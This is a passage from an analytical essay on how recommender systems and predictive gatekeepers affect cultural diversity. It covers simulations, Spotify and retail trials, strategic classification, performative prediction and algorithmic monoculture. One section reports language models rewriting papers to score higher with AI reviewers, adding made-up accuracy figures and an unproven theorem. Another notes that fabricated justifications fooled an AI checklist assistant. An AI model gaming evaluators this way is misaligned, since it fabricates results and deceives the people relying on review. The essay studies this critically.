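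People find a few low-ranked songs on their own, so the music service still gets some data about them, whereas a gate gets no data about the works it rejects (the selective labels problem).

### What the simulations assumed

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, began with a market of two products, white and black. Left alone, each customer buys white with probability p. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and customers accept the suggestion with probability r. If white and black both have a chance of taking the lead for good, white's long-run share of sales settles at one of two values:

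p(1 − r) + r, if white leads

p(1 − r), if black leads

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white gets 85% of sales if it leads, because half of customers accept the recommendation and 70% of the rest choose white anyway. If black leads, white gets only 35%. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that white ends up leading in about 73% of such markets. In the other 27%, a few early purchases lead to black getting 65% of sales, although only 30% of customers would have chosen it on their own. Early luck had a similar effect on songs in the Music Lab experiment.

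They then simulated a more complex market with 50 customers and 50 products, placed as points on a map. Customers prefer products close to them, but at first they know only some mainstream products and a few nearby ones. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily makes it more tempting. The supply of products never changes.

Fleder and Hosanagar measured aggregate diversity with the Gini coefficient of sales, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few products take nearly all sales. The table gives the average coefficient for different kinds of recommendation.

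| What the system recommended | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| Similar customers' favourites, with popular products marked down | 0.74 |
| Similar customers' favourites | 0.81 |
| The five best-selling products | 0.85 |

A filter that marked down popular products removed nearly all of the concentration. The average customer bought 1.83 different products, up from 1.67, but sales as a whole still became slightly more concentrated because customers were discovering the same products as each other. Under the standard filter, the average fell to 1.47, and sales as a whole also became less diverse.

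Most of the concentration depends on the assumption that a recommendation tempts people to buy as well as informing them. When Fleder and Hosanagar dropped that assumption, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by only 1.4%, and the filter that gave less weight to popular products lowered it by 1.4%. The second filter also increased diversity when customers strongly preferred variety, while the standard one still reduced it, but by less. If customers had previously relied on a best-seller list, either filter would have spread sales more widely, so whether a recommender narrows a market depends partly on what people used before.

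Chaney and colleagues simulated repeated retraining in communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They gave the users a steady supply of new items and compared several recommenders. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two listeners who have each played ten songs, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is harmless because people share tastes, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same users would have had with a recommender that knew their tastes perfectly.

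Recommenders trained only once made users slightly too similar for a while, but similarity then returned to the ideal level. With retraining at every step, every system except random recommendation made users more alike than their tastes warranted, and the excess kept growing without any matching gain in satisfaction. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like another user's. A recommender that gave everyone the same popularity ranking homogenised the whole population the most, and a content-based one the least.

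These results depend on the weight users give to an item's position in the ranking. Users in this model know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, so if position had no influence, they would pick their favourites whatever the ranking. The assumption is realistic in direction, but real listeners know much less about songs they haven't heard, so a recommender can help them more than this model allows. Homogenisation also isn't inevitable under retraining. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to correct for past recommendations could make users both less alike and better off. A service can do this only if it has recorded what it showed to whom.

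In both of these models, people's underlying tastes stay the same while their behaviour changes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the tastes themselves move. They followed a single user, so their model is about individual diversity and can't show whether different people become alike. In its simplest version, the user's interest in an item changes each time the item appears:

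next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If each showing raises a person's interest in an item by 10%, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and to about 13,800 after 100. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of runaway change "degenerate". If each showing instead cuts interest by 10% and then adds 0.2, interest settles at 2 wherever it starts. The narrowing therefore follows from assuming that exposure increases interest, and it needn't happen if people tire of what they see often.

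In a simulation where clicks changed the user's interests, each recommender system showed five items at a time from a pool of 100. Every system except one that chose items at random soon narrowed the user's strongest interests to about five items. More accurate systems did so faster because they were better at finding what the user would click on. Adding a little random noise to an accurate system sped up the narrowing, because the system then found items whose appeal grew even faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

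Steadily adding new items to the pool worked better. Random recommendation and the upper-confidence-bound rule, which favours items with uncertain prospects, then largely stopped the drift. A system with perfect information about the user's interests that always recommended the current favourites did not stop it at any rate of growth the researchers tried.

### What happened in a shop

An experiment can measure how readily people follow recommendations, which a simulation's designer has to assume. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a trial that a large North American retailer ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. It covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products, from groceries to video games. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel of items that people who viewed the same product had also viewed, and another tenth saw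 items that its buyers had also bought. The rest saw neither panel. The retailer retrained both systems every three days, so users' responses to recommendations shaped later recommendations several times during the trial.

Both systems significantly raised the Gini coefficient for the whole group's views and purchases, and the purchase-based one had the larger effect. The researchers compared equal-sized samples because group size alone increases the range of products bought. The table shows how purchases shifted among the shop's narrow product categories, such as speakers or desktop computers.

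| | No recommendations | Recommendations from purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Largest category's share of purchases | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Five largest categories' share | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Largest quarter of categories' share | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Average number of other categories linked to each of the top five by shared buyers | 36 | 52 |

The last row suggests that customers shopped across more categories even as their purchases became more concentrated in the biggest ones. The simulation with popular products marked down showed the same pattern. But the evidence on individual diversity is weak. Only about 1.5% of users bought anything, most buyers bought a single item, and Lee and Hosanagar found no clear overall change in the range of products each person bought.

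The less popular products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more. Suppose niche products sell 100 units and popular ones 900, and recommendations raise these figures to 102 and 948. The niche products' share falls from 10% to 9.7% even though their sales rise. A small producer might reasonably welcome the extra sales, unless shops use market share to decide what to stock.

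This trial provides the best experimental evidence that recommendation can concentrate demand, because the comparison group saw no recommendations and the researchers observed actual purchases. Its main limits are that it was short and tested only two systems, both collaborative filters. Lee and Hosanagar defend that choice on the grounds that, of the several hundred companies using recommenders from the firm that ran the trial, only two used content-based ones. That was a fair picture of retail in 2013, but it applies less to services that now analyse the text or sound of a work.

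### What happened with podcasts

Spotify's experiment with podcasts found the reverse on both counts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a model chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

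The personalised row increased podcast streams per user by 29%, almost entirely because more people started listening. To measure individual diversity, Holtz and colleagues used the entropy of each person's listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime:

entropy = −Σ s ln s

Entropy here is the sum of −s ln s over every category a person played, where s is the category's share of that person's streams. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, someone who splits their streams 90–10 between comedy and news scores 0.33, and an even split scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Personalisation also changed who listened, which could bias this comparison, but the researchers estimated a similar drop of 11.3% for people who would have listened under either system.

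Variety between listeners, measured by how far each person's mix of categories lay from the group's average mix, rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Streams also spread more evenly over individual podcasts, and the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular ones fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Personalisation had broadened the population's choices even though it narrowed each listener's.

The personalised row also turned many people who played no podcasts, and so had an entropy of zero, into listeners. Average entropy across everyone in the trial rose by 21%. Whether personalisation "reduced individual diversity" therefore depends on whether the comparison covers existing listeners or everybody who saw the row.

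Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the retailer's because of the setting, the algorithm and the way they measured diversity. The measure can't explain the whole difference, since they also calculated the Gini coefficient and it moved in the opposite direction from the retailer's. The comparison groups probably explain much of it. The retailer compared recommendations with none, while Spotify compared them with a popularity list. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the same collaborative filter made sales more concentrated than they were with no recommendations, but less concentrated than they were with a popularity list.

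The Spotify trial also didn't test the feedback loop between recommendations and listening, because the service chose the podcasts from data collected before the trial and never updated the recommendations during it. The result shows the effect of one round of personalisation, but it can't rule out the gradual homogenisation that Chaney and colleagues found under repeated retraining.

### Chosen and recommended music

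The evidence on music is larger in scale but can't establish cause. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied the listening histories of more than 100 million people in July 2019. They used about 850 million playlists to place songs on a kind of map, with songs that often shared a playlist close together. They then scored the diversity of each person's listening by how tightly the songs clustered around the songs' average position. On this measure, a funk song and a Gregorian chant are a more varied pair than two Beatles songs, a difference that counting distinct songs would miss.

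For the great majority of subscribers, the music Spotify selected was less varied than the music they chose themselves. Listeners whose tastes broadened over a year had also moved from Spotify's selections towards their own searches and playlists.

People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, in which case the recommender is only responding to a narrow mood. The category of selected music also included charts and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors, so algorithms can't account for the whole gap. Anderson and colleagues describe the link only as an association. The podcast trial makes a causal effect more plausible, but it concerned a different kind of listening.

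They also found that, among equally active users, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Users of the free version with varied tastes were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. If variety helps to cause this loyalty, Spotify has a commercial reason to protect variety, even if that means fewer clicks today. That reason is weaker if keen music fans simply tend to be both more adventurous and more loyal.

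Other studies have found that recommendations broadened demand. Lee and Hosanagar's review of earlier work includes two of them. Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2010 that YouTube's recommendations made video viewing more diverse overall, and a 2012 study found that Amazon's recommendations shifted demand towards niche products. Neither study could compare otherwise similar people with and without recommendations, so both are weaker evidence than the trials. But they fit the simulations' finding that a recommender's design, and what it replaces, can matter more than whether there is a recommender at all.

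### From recommenders to gates

A gatekeeper usually gives each work one score for everyone, while a recommender can show different works to different people. Findings that depend on this personalisation, or on the catalogue staying unchanged, don't apply to gatekeepers.

In the podcast trial, each listener's choices narrowed because the model matched podcasts to that person's known tastes, and the population's choices broadened because different people got different podcasts. A studio that scores every script on a single scale neither matches work to individual tastes nor gives different people different work. Its closest counterpart in the trial is the comparison group, where everyone of the same age group, gender and country saw the same ten popular podcasts. That group's listening was more concentrated than that of the group with personalised recommendations. The two simulations had similar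 results. In one, the best-seller list concentrated sales the most, and in the other, the shared popularity ranking homogenised the population the most. The success of personalised recommendation is therefore not evidence that a predictive gate will broaden culture.

In Fleder and Hosanagar's model of two products, white and black, r is the chance that customers accept a recommendation. The extreme case, r = 1, is equivalent to a gate that lets through only the product that has sold more so far. White's market share then ends up at either 100% or 0%. Customers' own preference, p, drops out of the formula, and because the products start level, each has an even chance of taking the whole market, even if 70% of customers prefer white. Real gates admit more than one work and start with an archive of past results, so the results won't be this arbitrary. But the example shows that strong control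 over supply can make sales a poor guide to what people would have chosen.

Part of the mechanism works differently when a predictor acts as a gatekeeper. A song on a streaming service becomes more visible as its plays accumulate, but an unmade film has no sales to build on, so a predictor can favour it only for resembling earlier successes or involving people who had them. Any rich-get-richer effect would therefore benefit genres, formats and established names, and individual works only through them. The retail trial offers some support, since purchases became concentrated in whole categories as well as in single products. This evidence is indirect because those categories grew through customers' choices among existing goods.

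The effect of position carries over most directly to gates, because it can contaminate their training data. Chaney and colleagues noted that Amazon and Netflix were already using their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce. If a streaming company trains a greenlighting model on viewing figures, those figures will partly reflect where its home screen placed each title. In the earlier example, two equally appealing songs had 100 plays and 16. A model that a record label trained on those figures would favour new songs that resemble the first. The company could correct for position if it logged what it showed, but an outside studio that sees only the totals could not.

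How far Jiang and colleagues' model applies depends on whether people come to like what they see often. If they do, a gate that keeps admitting the same kind of work will strengthen the taste it was trained to predict, and the next round of sales will seem to justify its choices. If they get bored, sales of that kind of work will fall and the gate's owner will notice. But the owner can't tell from sales what audiences would prefer instead if nobody has made it. The most effective remedy in the model was a constant supply of new items, and a gate controls that supply. A label may release more songs every year without adding much variety if they all had to pass the same test.

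Two reassuring findings about recommender systems don't apply to gatekeepers. The retailer's niche products sold more in absolute terms even as their share fell, but a rejected work sells nothing. The podcast trial's effects shrank quickly after it ended, and some disappeared, because the whole catalogue was still available when listeners returned to their old habits. A studio that stops screening scripts with a predictor can start commissioning unfamiliar work again, and some scripts it turned down may still find a producer. But audiences would have to wait for someone to make those films, and by then some of the writers may have given up.

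## How creators and applicants change their work to pass

A writer whose script scores badly can give up or rewrite it until it passes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this choice as a game between the owner of a decision rule and the people it is applied to. The paper begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school that admitted pupils by counting the books in their homes would choose well at first, but parents who heard about the rule could fill an attic with unread books.

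### When it pays to change a work

In the game, the gate's owner announces a rule, and each maker then decides whether to change the work. A maker does so only if

gain from passing > cost of the change

Suppose a gate admits scripts that score at least 60. Passing is worth $10,000 to a writer, and raising the score costs $500 a point. Writers will then pay to close any gap of less than 20 points, so every script that starts above 40 will pass.

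The owner can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 80. Only scripts that started above 60 are now worth rewriting to reach it, so almost the same scripts pass as if nobody had rewritten anything. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind from examples, as long as the effort required to make changes has a fairly simple structure. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers adapted only a little.

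The higher threshold costs good writers money, because a script that deserved 65 now needs 15 points of polish, at $7,500, to get in. Costs also differ between people. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models two groups, one of which can change its features more easily than the other. In the script example, a writer who pays $250 a point can reach 80 from above 40, while one who pays $1,000 a point has to start above 70, so the gate would admit a script that deserved 45 from the first writer and reject one that deserved 65 from the second.

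Owners often respond by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who have to estimate a hidden rule from examples. At Quilty's prices, a writer could have 20 drafts scored for about $1,000 and keep the changes that raised the score.

### Better work or just a better score

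The game assumes that every change is gaming. Buying books that nobody reads doesn't make a child a better pupil, so the school would like to judge families as they were before they bought them. But a screenwriter who fixes a dull second act may raise both the script's score and the film's chances of success. Gaming changes only the features a predictor sees (x), while real improvement also changes how the work would do (y). A predictor trained on past works has learned which features accompanied success but not which ones caused it, so it rewards both kinds of change.

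Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. How much a gate's score worsens as a measure depends largely on which changes raise it most easily. The gate does some good if the easiest way to score higher is to write a better script. But in the "la Caixa" example, a proposal scored higher without its ethics section, so an applicant could raise the score by deleting that section without changing the research.

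*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (Müller, 2026) argues that applicants for research funding already tailor their proposals to human judges. After almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and evaluator, Müller reports that applicants learn to play down uncertainty, promise specific results and stress feasibility. Some consultants advertise a 65% success rate in one European Union scheme, roughly three times the average, though some of that difference could come from choosing promising clients. The essay is an insider's opinion and contains no measurements of its own, but it is a plausible guide to how applicants would respond to a predictor. They might adapt even faster, since software can score a new draft every few minutes, while a panel may meet once a year.

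### A predictor that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts strategic classification into a broader theory. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it forecasts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise while its owner uses it, and ℓ for its error on a case Z. The usual response to changing data is to retrain, which means choosing the settings that best fit the data collected under the current model. A stable point is a model that already fits the data it produces as well as any model could, so retraining leaves it unchanged. In symbols, θ* is stable if

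θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ, which must be above zero, is the minimum sharpness with which the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the error's slope can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time.

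When people react too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, makers might crowd into a genre whenever its predicted chance of success is 50% or more, and the glut would make every work in it fail. When the prediction is below 50%, they would stay away, and the few works left would all succeed. The retrained forecast would then jump between 0% and 100% forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails. Large neural networks don't generally satisfy the requirement on γ, so a studio or funder using one can't rely on the guarantee.

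### Why a stable predictor can select badly

Even a stable predictor may be a poor basis for judging work. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to films. Suppose familiar films would succeed 70% of the time and unfamiliar ones 30% if a studio promoted them equally. The studio instead promotes films with higher forecasts more heavily, so a film's chance of success rises two percentage points for every ten its forecast is above 50%, and falls two for every ten below.

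| Training round | Familiar films: forecast | Familiar films: actual | Unfamiliar films: forecast | Unfamiliar films: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% | 26% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

By the stable point, the forecasts have lowered the success rate of unfamiliar films from 30% to 25%. Every forecast is then right, and an audit would find nothing wrong.

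Choosing the model with the smallest error wouldn't help. In this example, that model forecasts 83% and 17%, although the real chances under it are about 77% and 23%. It is slightly wrong about every film, but it pushes the outcomes closer to certainty, which lowers its average squared error. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the most accurate ones when forecasts have little influence. This is reassuring about accuracy, but a studio can't use it to learn which films audiences would have liked if all had been promoted equally. The audio drama company's predictor was also stable, in that each retraining returned the same 4% for unfamiliar scripts.

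### When producers specialise

Creators can adapt to a predictor without all making similar works. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, cite reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules, and that personalisation has led to cheap films for narrow audiences. They use a model to work out when producers competing for recommendations will all make the same kind of thing.

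Each work in the model has a level on several qualities, and each user weights those qualities differently. The recommender shows every user the work with the highest weighted total. Producers want to reach as many users as possible after subtracting the cost of production. In the simplest case there are two users, one who cares only about plot and one who cares only about music. A film with plot level a and music level b costs

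cost = (√(a² + b²))^k

A larger exponent k makes high overall quality disproportionately expensive. The table compares the cost of one film that reaches level 1 on both qualities with that of two films that each reach level 1 on one.

| k | One film for both users | Two specialised films |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

When k is at most 2, pleasing everyone with one film costs no more than making two. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies in the full competitive game with these two users, however many producers there are. At or below 2, there is an equilibrium in which all producers choose the same genre. Above 2, producers spread out over infinitely many blends of plot and music. Specialised producers can also make a profit, because fewer rivals compete in each genre, whereas profits fall to zero when everyone makes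 the same kind of work.

The model assumes that all producers have the same talents and costs and that the recommender knows every user's taste perfectly, so it can't predict how varied a real catalogue would be. It does show how scoring all work on a single scale can remove the incentive to specialise. If a studio scores films on plot plus music, the cheapest way to reach a total of 2 is level 1 on each, at an overall quality of 1.41. A film that relied on plot alone would need an overall quality of 2, which costs more for any k. The specialised films existed only because the recommender served the two users separately.

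### An experiment with makers

Experiments on recommender systems mostly study consumers, but Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, had people make images. They set up 128 separate markets for black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. In each of a market's 60 rounds, one participant saw the 12 latest images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels and added the result to the market. The 1,008 participants were told to make images that later participants would choose to build on.

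In half of the markets, participants could also see how often others had already chosen each image. Each of these markets was paired with one that started from the same image but did not show the counts.

Images in the markets with visible counts varied less in their pixels, apparent meaning and ancestry. Makers who saw the counts altered fewer pixels and stayed closer to the original's meaning. A separate group of people sorted the changes into types. With counts visible, makers were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different (odds ratio 0.84) and more likely to extend an existing pattern (odds ratio 1.18). These effects are modest. If 30% of changes had been fundamental without the counts, an odds ratio of 0.84 would lower that to about 26%.

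The counts seem to have replaced random choices more than considered ones. According to the study's statistical model, participants who saw the counts chose popular images more often and picked at random less often, but relied on the images' merits about as much as before. Random picks had given unpopular images a chance, much as exploration does in a gatekeeping system.

Independent raters judged the images from the first 48 rounds less attractive and less creative when makers had seen the counts. In the last 12 rounds the gap shrank and may have reversed, although that could be chance. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold changes help while images are crude, but that caution works better later, when most changes make a good image worse. If they are right, popularity feedback would do the most harm in a young art form or research field.

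The counts recorded past choices rather than predicting approval, and the experiment didn't screen out any images. Participants also never learned how their own images did. The experiment doesn't show whether the counts made people cautious directly or steered them to popular images that happened to prompt smaller changes. It is still good evidence that approval signals can affect what people make as well as what they select.

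### Papers rewritten for an AI reviewer

Academic papers offer a more direct test because an author can rewrite a paper for a particular reviewer. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to score better with AI reviewers, without running any new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale.

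Most of the gain in scores looks like gaming. The rewritten papers contained many more words of emphasis, such as "robust", and many more hedges, such as "may". The researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained made-up accuracy figures and another a theorem without a proof. The researchers found one addition reasonable, a section on the social impact of a method for making deepfakes. They didn't have independent experts compare the original and rewritten papers, so some of the gain may reflect clearer writing.

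The papers also grew more alike. Baumann and colleagues used software to turn each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched. Average similarity rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529.

The sample behind this figure is unclear. The paper reports 6,903 pairs from 60 papers, but 60 papers make only 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. The larger number is exactly what 118 documents would give, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the 118 included several versions of the same paper, some pairs would compare near-copies. Each paper also belongs to many pairs, so the study's very strong statistical significance is probably exaggerated. The direction of the change is believable, but the 6.5% is best treated as a rough estimate until someone explains the count.

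The cause of the convergence is also uncertain. Every rewrite was meant to raise a paper's score, so there is no comparison with papers that the same models only tidied up. The models' own writing habits might have made the papers just as similar without an AI reviewer. The measure also mixes wording with content. Sixty papers with the same phrases can still contain different ideas, which would be a much smaller loss than authors choosing the same questions.

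### A game between authors and reviewers

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) models how authors choose their research questions. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful checking and shortcuts such as judging by presentation. Either side may use AI or not. The table shows the paper's example, in which an acceptance is worth 1 to the author.

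| | Cost to the author | Accepted by careful reviewers | Accepted by reviewers using shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |
| Research designed for acceptance | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |

If all reviewers are careful, an author's average payoff is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 for exploratory research and 0.35 for research designed for acceptance. If all reviewers take shortcuts, the payoffs are 0.25 and 0.55. Authors therefore switch to research designed for acceptance once reviewers take shortcuts in more than a quarter of reviews. In the example, this research also adds to reviewers' workload, and reviewers benefit from taking shortcuts once more than half of authors produce it.

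The community therefore ends up in one of two stable states, depending mainly on where it starts. In the first, authors explore and reviewers check. In the second, authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. Reviewers accept 65% of submissions in both states, so publication counts are the same. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted paper of the other kind is worth 0.6, the second state produces 40% less value. Permanent careful audits would be certain to end the second state only if they covered more than 75% of submissions, which few conferences could manage.

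All of this depends on numbers that Liu and colleagues say they made up for illustration. When they set the value of a paper designed for acceptance at 1.2, the second state became the better one. They list three things that nobody has yet measured together: whether shortcuts raise the relative reward for writing to please reviewers, whether a heavier workload makes reviewers check less, and whether the resulting research is worth less. Counting AI-written reviews wouldn't settle the second point, because a reviewer may check a paper carefully and use a model only to polish the review. They also note that rewriting a finished paper, as Baumann and colleagues did, can show how much presentation matters but not what exploratory research requires or contributes. The model helps identify what to measure, but it isn't evidence that science is in the bad state.

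### Rewards for being a little different

An accurate predictor might even encourage some novelty. Mauskapf and Askin found that the biggest hits differ slightly from other songs of their time, a pattern researchers call optimal differentiation. A predictor that had learned this pattern would give lower scores to close copies of current hits as well as to very strange songs, so a songwriter who tested drafts against it would write songs less like everyone else's.

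A predictor would lead songwriters toward unusual sounds only if it compared each song with others of the moment, whereas Hit Song Science looked for resemblance to past hits. A sound that is pleasantly unusual this year also becomes ordinary once enough songwriters adopt it. Songwriters could then move to different new sounds, which would increase variety, but if they all search with the same software, they may well find the same one.

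The finding comes from songs that had already charted, so it compares big hits with smaller ones. A label choosing among unreleased demos faces a much wider range. Famous artists may also have more freedom to experiment, in which case part of the reward for being different would be a reward for being famous. Still, the finding is a fair objection to the idea that predicting approval always favours the most typical work. The works at risk are the very unusual ones, which a predictor of approval would keep rejecting.

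### Checking claims instead of predicting approval

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should test the claims in scientific papers rather than predict human scores. Software could link each main claim to its evidence, rerun the code, repeat an experiment with different random starting points or search for counterexamples. Human reviewers would then weigh the results. Journals and conferences would also audit some accepted papers at random, so that a fragile result would remain a risk to its authors after publication.

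Their argument rests on a simple model. Reviewers check a share q of papers and judge the rest by appearances. If r is the variance of the errors in those quick judgements divided by the variance in the papers' true value, the correlation between scores and true value is

correlation = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

With r = 4, the correlation is 0.45 if reviewers check nothing and 0.71 if they check half of the papers. The published formula overstates the benefit of partial checking because it applies a blend of the two kinds of judgement to every paper, although reviewers are described as checking some papers and not others. Correcting this removes the square from the formula, and checking half of the papers then raises the correlation only to 0.58.

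The model also covers authors, who divide their effort between sound work and polish. Polish is more rewarding when checks are rare. If it is more rewarding than even the first bit of effort on soundness, a self-interested author puts all their effort into polish, and this can happen at a journal whose scores have been reliable in the past. Software that copies reviewers' scores would make the problem worse by letting authors find out with little effort which polish works.

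Defenders of score prediction can reply that no one knows the truth about a paper when an editor has to decide, and that reviewers' scores at least reflect a field's standards. In their paper, You and colleagues call this view credible but point out that the scores come from overworked people whose shortcuts the model would copy. Their objection is the stronger argument where software can run a check. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in papers produced by automated research systems. The auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the records of how the work was done. A journal that wanted this higher accuracy would have to require the records as well as the paper.

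Checking also changes how much effort gaming takes. Replacing a few adjectives takes almost none, while faking a result that holds up when the code is rerun can be harder than doing the experiment properly. Some checks are much weaker. At a machine-learning conference in 2024, organisers tried an AI assistant that examined authors' answers to a checklist, and made-up justifications could fool it.

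Good checks can establish that a result is sound, but a journal with more sound papers than it wants to publish still has to decide which ones matter. Grant proposals have few results to check. Checks are almost useless for films, songs and novels, because a thriller, for example, makes no claim that software could test.

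## Many gates with one predictor, compared with human gatekeepers

A novelist can send a rejected manuscript to another publisher. Suppose ten publishers each accept 10% of the manuscripts they receive. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given manuscript is 0.9^10, or 35%, so it has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. If all ten use the same predictor and threshold, they all give the same answer, and the chance of at least one acceptance falls to 10%.

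Ten publishers that each accept 100 of the same 1,000 manuscripts make 1,000 offers in total, whether they judge independently or share a predictor. Independent publishers spread these offers over about 651 manuscripts, while publishers that share a predictor all choose the same 100. Sharing a predictor therefore raises the number of writers with no offer from about 349 to 900. No publisher could tell this from its own records, because its acceptance rate is 10% in both cases.

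A monoculture arises when many decision makers rely on the same predictor or on closely similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop.

### How a more accurate predictor can lower the total

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lead to worse choices overall even if it is more accurate than each of the people it replaces. Their model is about hiring, but they also mention that hit songs could be missed.

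In the model, candidates have true values that nobody can observe. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate on its ranking, and the second hires the top remaining candidate on its own.

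The same thing can happen with two publishers and three manuscripts, one of which would be a hit while the others would sell almost nothing. In one version of the model, the Mallows model, each pair of manuscripts in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the publishers' editors, an editor ranks the hit first 57% of the time and last 14% of the time. If it is 2.2 for the algorithm, the algorithm ranks the hit first 60% of the time and last 12% of the time. The table shows each publisher's chance of getting the hit.

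| | Publisher A | Publisher B | Either publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own editors | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| A uses the algorithm, B an editor | 46.3% | 43.1% | 89.4% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.8% | 43.8% | 87.6% |

Each publisher is better off with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than when they relied on editors. If the shared ranking puts the hit last, neither publisher will take it, whereas a second editor might notice what the first one missed. The total is highest when one publisher uses the algorithm and the other uses an editor.

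Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some more accurate algorithm will create this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second, which makes an independent opinion worth having. Second, a firm that picks after a competitor must do better when the competitor used a less accurate ranking, because that competitor is less likely to have taken the best candidate.

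Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, sharing an algorithm has no effect in itself, so firms should use the most accurate ranking. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. In one example, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. A much better algorithm removes the problem. If the algorithm in the publishing example ranked the hit first 64% of the time, sharing it would raise the chance that someone publishes the hit to 89.7%. The result is a good reason to judge a predictor by more than how well it works for one user, but it isn't evidence of large losses.

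### When the number of places is fixed

The ten publishers' arithmetic depends on them leaving places empty. With one predictor, they make 1,000 offers but publish only 100 books, because each successful writer gets ten offers and accepts one. A publisher with a list to fill would make more offers further down the ranking. If each had room for exactly ten books, they would publish 100 books and leave out 900 writers whether or not they shared a predictor. On these grounds, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the most common objection to monoculture, that it shuts more people out.

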